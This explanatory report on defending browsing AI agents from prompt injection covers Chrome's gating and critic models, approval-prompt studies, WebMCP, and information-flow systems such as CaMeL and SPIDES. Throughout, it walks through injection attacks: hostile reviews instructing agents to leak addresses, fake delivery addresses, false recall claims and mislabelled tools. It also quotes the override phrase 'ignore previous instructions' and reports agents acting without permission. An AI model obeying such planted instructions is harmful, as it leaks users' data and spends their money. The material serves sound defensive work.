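| Injection classifier | Whether a page contains an attack | A model's judgement |
| Sensitive-site warning | Whether to ask before opening a banking or medical site | Code, using a list of sites |
| Other confirmations | Whether to ask before a payment, message or similar step | A model's judgement, at least in part |

Browser code can restrict the agent to its list of sites, but a model helps write that list. Trail of Bits' extended same-origin rule avoids relying on a model by counting origins, but it blocks ordinary tasks that need two sites. Chrome allows those tasks, with the tradeoff that its gating function will sometimes admit the wrong site.

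The critic is harder to attack than the planner because it does not read the hostile page. Parker claims only that nobody can poison it "directly" from the web. A hijacked planner could still pass on the attacker's words if the details of an action include the text the agent is about to type. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", which is too confident for a component that relies on a model's judgement. Neither post gives an error rate for the critic or the gating function.

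### Three attacks on the kettle order

**A hostile site outside the set.** A comment under the magazine's test tells AI agents to confirm the price on a site the attacker owns. The origin gate should stop this, because Chrome checks a new site's relevance before opening it. If the agent tries to add the employee's details to the address, the address check should block the request even if the gate has wrongly let the site through. The gate also protects webmail and payroll, because neither is relevant to kettles. A gate like this would probably have stopped Brave's attack on Comet before the agent reached Gmail.

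An attacker can get past the gating function by setting up a site that appears to sell kettles. The function cannot read the site's pages, so it is unlikely to reject a plausible name. Some tasks also need a private site. If the employee asks for "the kettle my manager described in her email", webmail and the supplier both belong in the sets, and Chrome allows the agent to carry data from one to the other.

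**A hostile review on a site inside the set.** The supplier's site carries the earlier kettle review, which contains an instruction for agents to publish the delivery address in a new review. The origin sets do not stop an attack that stays on one site, and neither does the extended same-origin rule. The classifier may flag the review, although detectors often miss new wordings. The critic is the better defence here because the review's persuasive wording never reaches it, and publishing a review does not help to buy a kettle. Chrome is also meant to ask the employee before it submits a web form.

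A reviewer who only wants to change which kettle the agent chooses has an easier job. Suppose the review falsely claims that the manufacturer has recalled the top-rated model and recommends another, and the agent puts that one in the basket. The critic doesn't have the magazine's test, so it cannot detect that this is the wrong kettle.

A harmful action can look relevant to the task. Suppose a seller's listing says that office orders must go to a "verification depot" at an address the attacker controls, and the agent enters that address in the supplier's delivery form. The site is in the agent's allowed set, and every order needs a delivery address. The critic could catch the problem only if its input included both the address and the office's location. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, notes that attackers can often reframe injected behaviour to fit the task, whereas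 an obviously critical action, such as opening the camera, is more likely to trigger a prompt. The last layer of defence is the employee, who has to notice at checkout that the address is wrong.

### When Chrome asks and what the user sees

According to Google's help page, Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it starts a task, sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. It also needs permission before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and it never receives the password.

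The qualification "aims to" matters because the same page warns that Gemini may mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. A deployer therefore cannot rely on Gemini to always stop at the payment step.

While the agent works, a log in the tab lists its steps, and the user can stop it at any time. Google's illustration of a T-shirt order shows the steps so far and a "Take over task" button beside the shop's page. Taking over is a better check than approving the agent's description of an action, because the employee sees the supplier's checkout page with the price, quantity and address. But a log entry such as "entered delivery address" would not show that the address came from a seller's listing.

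### Whether people notice a wrong action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

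The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
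| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when they saw more information, but they also took longer. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen that stated it than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a breach depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitor that would write it in a working system detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the ones it missed.

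Half the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than an employee would normally encounter. People who have seen hundreds of harmless prompts probably pay less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

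Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Neither point fully explains the decline within a session. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the classifier would become the default in most Claude apps, so the two companies now differ in how much they ask of the user.

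People also describe approving by habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

Warnings often fail to alert users to a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Of those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% later reported anything unusual, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. People with technical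 expertise did slightly worse than the others in all three groups. The paper's method section describes groups of about 100 people each, but its results table appears to give 183, 60 and 60, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate.

### How far to rely on confirmation

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, found that human oversight did help. Its 22 participants did some tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, doing others. They avoided a harmful pre-ticked box 33.3% of the time when working alone and 80.0% when overseeing the agent. For confusingly worded options, the rate rose from 45.5% to 81.8%. The agent may account for some of the improvement, because Operator had paused for confirmation on both tasks when the researchers tested it alone. Participants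 also tended to follow the agent's path and became less aware of the manipulation around it. Nobody had hijacked the agent, so this is weak evidence about injection.

People's answers also depend on the kind of question. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% partly reflects how many requests are harmless, but the gap suggests that people do exercise judgement when questions are rare and they can understand the consequences. An employee asked once to check an order may well notice that the kettle is going to the wrong city, an error the critic has no way to detect.

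Confirmation is therefore worth keeping for a few actions that are hard to undo, provided the user can see the relevant facts on the website itself. It is a poor choice as the only defence for anything the deployer can't accept losing. Google's help page describes monitoring as the most important protection and holds the user responsible for what Gemini does. This expects too much of users, because constant monitoring would use up much of the time the agent saves.

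Asking the user for approval less often is sensible only if something else limits the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to ask less often. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limits enforced by code. "Always allow" also reduces interruptions, but it silently widens what a hijacked agent can do.

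### When websites offer tools to the agent

Chrome's agent mostly uses pages designed for people. WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets websites give agents tools to use instead. Sites can test it in a public trial, and Google's WebMCP documentation (2026), updated on 7 October, still describes it as subject to change.

In June, Google (2026) published security guidance for developers of agents that use these tools, warning of two routes for an attack. In a malicious manifest, the site hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. In a contaminated output, a legitimate site's tool returns text from a third party, such as a hostile review of the kettle. Either can affect an agent working in the user's logged-in session.

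Some of the recommended checks are ordinary code. The agent's program should reject any tool response over a set length, since long responses give an attacker more room for malicious instructions. It should limit the agent to sites relevant to the task. It should also ask the user before running a tool, unless the tool's description or its `readOnlyHint` label clearly indicates that the tool changes nothing.

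Skipping confirmation for tools labelled `readOnlyHint` is safe only when the site is honest. An attacker can attach the label to a tool that places an order, and the agent would then place the order without asking the user. A cautious developer would ignore the label on unfamiliar sites and ask anyway, although this adds to the prompts that people learn to dismiss.

Other checks depend on a model. Google recommends spotlighting, which marks untrusted text as data. Tagging the text, as Reddy and Gujral proposed for Copilot, adds few tokens, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the rest of the text appear trusted. Encoding the text in Base64, which represents it as letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but uses about 33% more tokens. The model still has to decode the text to use it, and may then follow instructions in it.

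A classifier should scan the page and the tool descriptions before any tool runs, then scan each result. If it finds an injection in a result, the program should return an error and withhold the text from the agent. A critic should compare the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, and check that the agent passes on personal data only when the tool needs it. The critic catches a delivery-date tool that asks for a card number, but it is less useful against one that secretly places an order, because the attacker chose the name the critic sees.

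In its companion guidance for websites (2026), Google asks sites to add `untrustedContentHint` to tools that return outside text and `consequentialHint` to those with serious effects, such as a money transfer. A hostile site can omit these labels, so they are most useful against contaminated outputs, where the site's operator has an interest in warning the agent about text written by others.

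## Enforcing rules on where data may flow

In Chrome, one model helps decide which sites are relevant to a task, and another judges whether an action serves the user. With information-flow control, ordinary code decides whether to allow each action by checking where the data behind it came from and who may read that data, so the wording of an injection does not affect the check.

### One model plans, another reads

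*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores untrusted text in named variables and passes only the names to the privileged model.

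Suppose an employee asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the employee reads the summary.

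If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. It is allowed to answer the privileged model directly only when the controller can check the answer against a fixed list of answers, such as "invoice" or "complaint".

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. A hijacked summary could also persuade the employee to paste private data into an attacker's website.

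### CaMeL and an address found on a web page

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by tracking the source of each value. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the sales address on a supplier's website and email an order there. Before it sees the page, CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program along these lines:

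```
page = open_page(supplier_site)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the sales address", page)
send_email(recipient=address, body=order)
```

An attacker has left a comment on the page claiming that orders now go to a different address, which the attacker owns. The quarantined model returns that address. With only the dual-model pattern in place, the controller would email the order to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read the comment.

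CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records that `address` came from `page`. Strangers can write on the page, so the address counts as untrusted. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is among the employee's known contacts, the email goes out. Otherwise the employee has to approve it.

The rule cannot check whether the address is correct. A new supplier's real address triggers the same question as the attacker's, so the employee still has to tell them apart. CaMeL's developers, quoted by Willison, acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the rules and that frequent questions tire users.

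### Two labels and two rules

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, an approach that dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries provenance labels for integrity (how much it is trusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). When a program combines data, the result takes the strictest of its sources' labels.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures, which only Alex and Priya may see. It also reads an email from Marco asking about the figures, and only Alex and Marco may see that email. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, and Alex is the only one. The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking.

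Two rules provide most of the protection. Untrusted data must not influence actions with consequences, which blocks injections. Private data may go only to recipients allowed to read it, which blocks leaks.

Labels spread quickly, however, because anything a model writes after reading an untrusted page may reflect that page. The code therefore has to treat the whole context window as untrusted. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), slows this down by hiding content in a variable when revealing it would make the context window's label stricter, and letting the model read everything else.

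### Why browsing is harder

An agent with fixed tools might call `send_email(recipient, subject, body)`, and a rule can refer to each argument. A browsing agent calls something like `click(101)`, which could open a menu, place an order or reset a password, depending on the page. The agent also has to read the page to find its buttons, and the same page contains reviews and advertisements. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "web entanglement problem".

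In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept the planner away from the screen by having it write every branch in advance, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. As the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the plan's checks. The plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for an agent with fixed tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan but can influence which branch it takes. The researchers hid a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and the agent's routine for closing such banners took it to the attacker's site.

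Another approach is to hide the untrusted parts of a page from the planner. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. The planner sees a placeholder such as "review" instead of the text. It can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a number, a date, true or false, or an item from a list, none of which can contain an instruction. None of the injections the researchers tried succeeded. The planner could still receive a false answer, and it could not complete tasks that needed free text, such as reporting which feature a user had requested, unless the user approved the text first.

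### How SPIDES labels pages and checks actions

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft, applies both rules to a browsing agent. It assumes that the user keeps a list of trusted websites and has accounts only on those. An attacker may run a whole website, post text on a trusted one or control a frame within it, such as an advertisement. *SPIDES* also assumes that once a model has read untrusted content, the attacker can choose everything the model writes. It does not cover attacks on the browser or flaws such as cross-site scripting, so it would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, which delivered a website's text as the user's own request.

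Operators of trusted sites label the parts of their pages. A shop would mark its reviews as untrusted and a saved delivery address as readable only by the user and the shop. Unlabelled parts of a trusted site count as trusted and public, while everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public.

On a product page for a kettle, the agent would see the product name and price, with `[var_2]` in place of the latest review and `[var_3]` in place of the delivery address. It can send a variable to a quarantined model, which stores its answer in another variable. The agent can also read a variable's contents itself, but its context window then takes on that variable's label, and the context window's label can only become stricter.

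Before each action, code compares the labels of the context window and of any variables the action uses with these conditions:

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Read the page or switch tabs | Nothing |
| Open a page, click or submit on a trusted site | No untrusted data involved |
| Open a page, click or submit on another site | No untrusted data involved, or the site may read all the data involved |
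| Type or choose an option without submitting, on any site | No untrusted data involved, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Run code in the browser | Blocked |

If an action other than running code fails its check, SPIDES asks the user. Brave's attack on Comet would have failed at the first step outside Reddit because, even if the agent had revealed the hidden comment to itself, it would have needed the user's approval to open their account page on a trusted site.

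The rules also interfere with legitimate tasks. If the employee asks for the kettle with the best reviews, the agent has to use information from the reviews to choose one. Its context window then becomes untrusted, and every later click on the shop's site needs approval.

### What SPIDES guarantees and what it costs

If the labels are correct and the other assumptions hold, no action that could use the user's account depends on untrusted data unless the user approves the action. Private data goes to an unauthorised site only if the user approves or no untrusted content influenced the transfer. The second exception lets an agent copy an order number from the company's purchasing system to a supplier's form without asking, which Trail of Bits' extended same-origin rule would forbid. Because of this exception, SPIDES can also miss leaks caused by the model's own mistakes.

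SPIDES records permitted readers by website, so it cannot distinguish a private page from a public one on the same site. In one test, a hostile message on a social network instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. The rules would let the agent type the address into the profile but not click "Save changes". All 25 attempts failed against SPIDES, and all 25 succeeded against SOPGuard, which checks only transfers between sites. The attack might work against SPIDES on a site that publishes changes as the user types, because SPIDES assumes that typing alone has no consequences.

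Mistakes in the labels can cause failures that are harder to notice. If an employee has an account on a site missing from the trusted list, SPIDES treats private data there as public and does not treat clicks there as actions under the employee's account. If the list includes a site run by an attacker, the attacker can label an injection as trusted.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages that they built and labelled. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to move between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to cause an unauthorised action and half to leak private data. In most attacks, as soon as the injection reached the main model, the test program replaced the model's chosen actions with the attacker's.

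None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, and between 4.6% and 6.8% against content masking. The attacks that got past masking used false data instead of instructions.

A rate of zero mostly confirms that the program follows its design. It also depends on an ideal user who rejects every request that an attacker has influenced. In Hossain and colleagues' study, real people approved many unsafe requests. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, so a deployer should expect some attacks to succeed because users approve them.

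The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, calculated from the results the researchers report separately for two types of task. The researchers approved every request in these runs, so many of the completed tasks would have needed an employee's attention.

| Agent's model | No defence | SPIDES | Content masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
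| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

SPIDES lowered performance by 5 to 11 percentage points with three of the models. It raised performance with Opus 5.5, for a reason that has little to do with injections. The provider's safety filters blocked some requests that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that text from the main model. The estimated cost of running a task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

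SPIDES sometimes interrupts the user less often than SOPGuard, which applies a simpler rule. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on one site against the regular price on another. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four.

The labels are the main obstacle to using SPIDES on the open web. The researchers compare them to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But the researchers invented the label format, and a shop gains little from adopting it until many of its customers use agents that read it.

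### Prismata: a model infers the labels

Prismata needs no labels from site operators. A web page's code forms a tree in which a button sits inside a section, that section sits inside a larger one, and so on up to the whole page. For each button, link and form field, Prismata gives a model the user's task, the element's own text and the chain of sections around it. The model decides whether the task needs that element. A review elsewhere on the page is outside this chain, so it cannot affect the decision.

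Prismata also works down each chain from the top, hiding everything below the current level. When it reaches a section called "Customer Reviews", it labels the contents as written by users before any model reads them. Another model, given only the task, selects the kinds of content the agent needs. Ordinary code then removes the rest and makes any remaining user content read-only. An agent buying a kettle could read the reviews but not reply to one or open the password-reset page.

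Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, with three kinds of hostile pop-up. Prismata reduced the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent interacted with the pop-up, from an average of 85.5% to 0.7%. It lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6% when there were no attacks, but raised it from 4.5% to 23.0% under attack.

In a further test on 20 tasks, attackers could revise the pop-ups over several rounds, but none succeeded against Prismata. The results on WASP, another benchmark, are weak evidence because only one of its attacks worked even without the defence. The tests do not cover screenshots or images.

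Prismata's guarantee is weaker than that of SPIDES because a model assigns the labels. Keeping an attacker's text away from the model prevents manipulation, but the model can still make mistakes. For example, it might decide that a task about an order confirmation needs the "Change email address" button, and the code would then enforce that bad permission. The researchers compared six models with an expert on 20 pages. The expert would also have allowed more than 93% of the elements each model allowed, but an attacker may need only one wrongly allowed button.

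The attacker's text can also reach the labelling model if it is in the chain above a button and nothing before it marks it as user content. Villa and colleagues found this in 94 of 90,408 cases, or about 0.1%. That figure is an estimate, because language models did most of the labelling for that survey too.

Nikolić and colleagues reduced this exposure by removing all text from a page before a model identified the parts to mask. The model found every kind of untrusted element they had labelled by hand on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

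### Whether the rules are worth their cost

The main reason to enforce data-flow rules in code is that attackers keep trying. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded far more often once they could revise an injection, but rewording does not help against code that never reads the injection. The guarantee these rules provide also holds when the model changes, so the deployer does not need to re-establish it after each vendor update.

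Flow rules also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks, and the loss can be larger than the few percentage points in the SPIDES results. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) observe in *APPA* that conventional label tracking either blocks harmless work or leaves an agent stuck for the rest of a task once it has read untrusted data. Their system lets an agent recover under set policies, and they recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. *GIF* (2026) traces the problem to language models themselves. Any word in the context window may slightly affect any later word, so a strict rule has to assume that every earlier word influenced every later one. The paper proposes measuring how much influence a passage had and acting only when it is large. This would let agents complete many more tasks, but it would replace a firm rule with a threshold that attackers could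 try to stay below.

Some requests directly conflict with the rules. If an employee asks an agent to do whatever the boss requests in an email, the email's contents must determine the agent's actions. Code can allow this only if the deployer has decided to trust emails from the boss and the code can verify that the boss sent this one.

Writing the rules also takes skilled work. *SPA* (2026) points out that with detailed rules for each tool, the guarantee depends on every rule being correct and complete. To connect a new set of tools to the experimental gateway Microsoft released, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels along, and write or choose a policy. Content masking took less effort. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 short patterns to mark the untrusted regions on each site they labelled by hand. A deployer can manage this work for ten internal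 tools, but not for every site its staff might visit.

False information is the hardest objection to answer because it may not break any rule about where data flows. Suppose a review falsely claims that the manufacturer has recalled the best kettle. Under SPIDES, the quarantined model can read the review and write a misleading comparison, which the agent can show to the employee without approval. If the agent itself places an order based on the claim, SPIDES requires the employee's approval, but the employee has to know that the recall never happened to catch the mistake.

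Designers can limit the damage by having the quarantined model read each review separately, so that one hostile review cannot change how the model reads the others. An attacker then needs many reviews to shift the overall result. When the agent has to find one item among many, Nikolić and colleagues also suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. Neither measure helps much if the answer depends on a single page. In that case the deployer still needs a model that does not take page content at face value, or a person who checks the claim against another source.

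Enforced rules on data flow are most valuable for actions that can do harm whether or not the agent's answer is true, such as sending customer records to a stranger or changing a password. For an agent that only reads public pages and writes summaries, they add overhead and prevent little harm.

### What a deployer can use now

Developers can already apply such rules to agents that use fixed tools, including retrieval assistants. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a version of FIDES. The feature is experimental and, according to Microsoft's documentation, works only in Python. Developers label the data each tool returns and mark which tools must not run after the agent has read untrusted content. They can also set a limit on how sensitive the data a tool sends may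 be.

A developer building a mailbox assistant might label outside email as untrusted and internal files as private, then prevent the assistant from sending private data to outsiders. The documentation describes a trial mode that applies labels without blocking anything, so a deployer can see which ordinary tasks the rules would interrupt.

The May announcement warns that the framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the documentation says the default is untrusted and public. Either way, a developer who forgets to label the customer database leaves its records marked as public, so the rule against leaks will not protect them. A deployer should label every source explicitly and test the result with invented records.

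The list of outbound channels must also be complete. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts outside an allowlist as public channels. That would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent data through an allowlisted Teams service.

GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can already attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, experimentally supports enforcing rules based on those labels. Developers who build their own agents can consult *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which applies designs of this kind to ten example applications.

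For agents that drive a browser, enforcing these rules within a page is still at the research stage. The code for SPIDES and for content masking is public, but deployers would have to supply the labels themselves. Labelling is most realistic for a few internal applications. Nikolić and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of GitLab behind a proxy that added their labels to each page, and a company could do the same with its purchasing system. On the open web, the released options are coarser. Chrome's origin sets, for example, limit which sites an agent may use but not which text on a page may influence it.

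## Official guidance on whether and how to deploy

The controls now available to deployers on the open web are coarse, so which tasks they give a browsing agent matters a great deal. Governments have begun to advise on this. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

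### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented incident. The last column of the table shows how each group applies to a browsing agent.

| Risk group | The agencies' example | A counterpart in browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits that access and approves payments. | An agent that only compares kettles can also open the employee's payroll account. |
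| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up, so a compromised component can keep using them. | An "always allow" setting chosen for one purchase still applies months later. |
| Behaviour | An agent asked to install a patch and "clean up" also deletes the firewall logs, because its permissions allow it. | An agent follows an instruction in a review. |
| Structural | One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions then spread to other agents. | An agent that reads web pages passes a false recall notice to one that places orders. |
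| Accountability | Several agents produce a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which decision caused it. | Nobody can tell which page led to a wrong order. |

The agencies don't give injection its own risk group. They describe it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and return to it under behaviour risks. They mention web search only twice, once as a way for injections to enter the context window and once as a kind of access that testers should vary. They don't discuss browsers, cookies or logged-in sessions, although these determined how far Brave's attack on Comet could go.

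Some of the advice therefore needs interpretation. For example, the agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. A browsing agent sends a request every time it opens a page, so a literal reading would require approval for every page. A deployer could let the agent open approved sites freely and require approval before it visits a new site or submits a form.

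### What counts as a low-risk task

The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. For example, nobody can reliably take back a sent email, while reading a public page usually changes nothing.

The risk depends more on what the agent can access than on what the user asks it to do. In Brave's attack, the user only wanted a summary of a Reddit page, but the agent could also read their email. David C writes in the NCSC's December 2025 post that when a model can use tools, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to them. For an agent in an employee's browser, the deployer can ask what a stranger could do at that employee's unlocked computer. If the stranger could read the customer database, even summarising a web page is not low-risk.

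David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do. He concludes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

However, limiting an agent's tools does not stop hidden instructions from changing its answers. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which an applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. A recruiter who reads every CV anyway can probably tolerate some wrong scores. A company that automatically rejects applicants based on the scores could turn away good candidates without finding out.

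The agencies also suggest simplifying or dropping low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent. A company that often buys the same kettle could use a standing order with one supplier, so product reviews could not influence the purchase.

### Increasing access in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw them. In the kettle example, the agent might first compare public product pages without an account. It could later fill a basket at one supplier, and eventually place orders below a fixed price.

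The official guidance sets no thresholds for moving from one stage of deployment to the next. A pilot without incidents is weak evidence that an agent is secure, because injections are so rare on the open web that an agent opening 10,000 typical pages would probably encounter none. Before extending access, a deployer should test the agent with planted injections and check that it can't exceed its limits even when an injection succeeds.

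Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes the NCSC's own summary of the joint guidance. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken strictly, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would rule out most agents, since the joint guidance describes their decisions as opaque. Containment is easier to check because a tester can try to make the agent exceed its limits.

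### Recommendations that bear on browsing

**Separate identities.** The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and only the permissions it needs. An agent in an employee's logged-in browser doesn't meet this standard, because it acts on websites under the employee's identity. The deployer can come closer to meeting it by giving the agent its own browser and its own account with the supplier, if the supplier offers accounts with limited rights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common login standards were designed for more predictable software, and suggests that agents may need new web standards.

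The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. Expiry would limit the damage from an attack like ShadowPrompt, in which researchers stole a token that gave lasting access to a Google account. But it wouldn't have prevented Brave's attack, because the agent read the email and posted the login code during a single task. Limiting what a credential can do is therefore at least as important as limiting how long it lasts.

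The agencies propose separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. They don't specify what a reader may pass to an actuator, though much of the protection depends on it. Suppose one agent reads product pages without access to an account, and another uses the account to place orders. If the reader can pass on free text, a hostile review can reach the ordering agent. If ordinary code between them accepts only product numbers from the supplier's catalogue, the review can still cause the wrong purchase but cannot give the ordering agent instructions. The ordering agent also needs a way to order without reading the reviews, such as a form that takes product numbers.

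The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This adds little protection if the agents use the same model and read the same hostile page, because they may all make the same mistake. A checker that sees only the proposed action, like the critic in Chrome, is harder to mislead.

**Approval points.** Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, because a hijacked agent could decide not to ask. Chrome only partly meets this standard, because a model helps decide when to ask for some confirmations. On a supplier's site that the deployer knows, code can recognise the checkout page and always stop there. Such a rule is much harder to write for the open web, where code often can't tell what a click will do.

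A fixed approval point still depends on how carefully the person reviews the request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts can create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them. Anthropic's testers rarely rejected a dangerous command, which is consistent with that warning.

**Isolation.** The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems to limit the damage from a failure. For browsing, this favours a separate browser or virtual machine without the employee's cookies.

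The NCSC added more detail in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC includes logged-in sessions when considering the damage an agent could do. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and using allowlists or "service-aware" proxies for the connections an agent needs. A domain allowlist would have permitted EchoLeak's request to Teams, which is why a proxy should be service-aware. Blocking by default suits an agent that uses ten known sites, but it would constantly obstruct one that researches new suppliers across the web.

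Reports of the NCSC's advice differ on when an agent needs a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine links the recommendation to higher-risk deployments, whereas Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advises organisations always to use one. The stricter version is sensible for browsing agents, because even summarising a page can bring in hostile text. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately and to make it easy for other websites to trace the agent's activity back to the organisation. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

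### Injection filters and lists of bad phrases

The joint guidance, which the NCSC co-wrote, recommends filters that detect injections. This appears to conflict with a post by David C that the NCSC published five months earlier. He warned against blocking "known bad" content, such as any page with the phrase "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

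The agencies also recommend filtering by "semantic analysis", which is based on what a text means and not only on the phrases it contains. They claim only that controls on input can "partially mitigate" common risks. David C likewise accepts techniques that make attacks harder, such as marking outside text as data, but he objects to treating any of them as a cure. He advises buyers to beware of products marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection.

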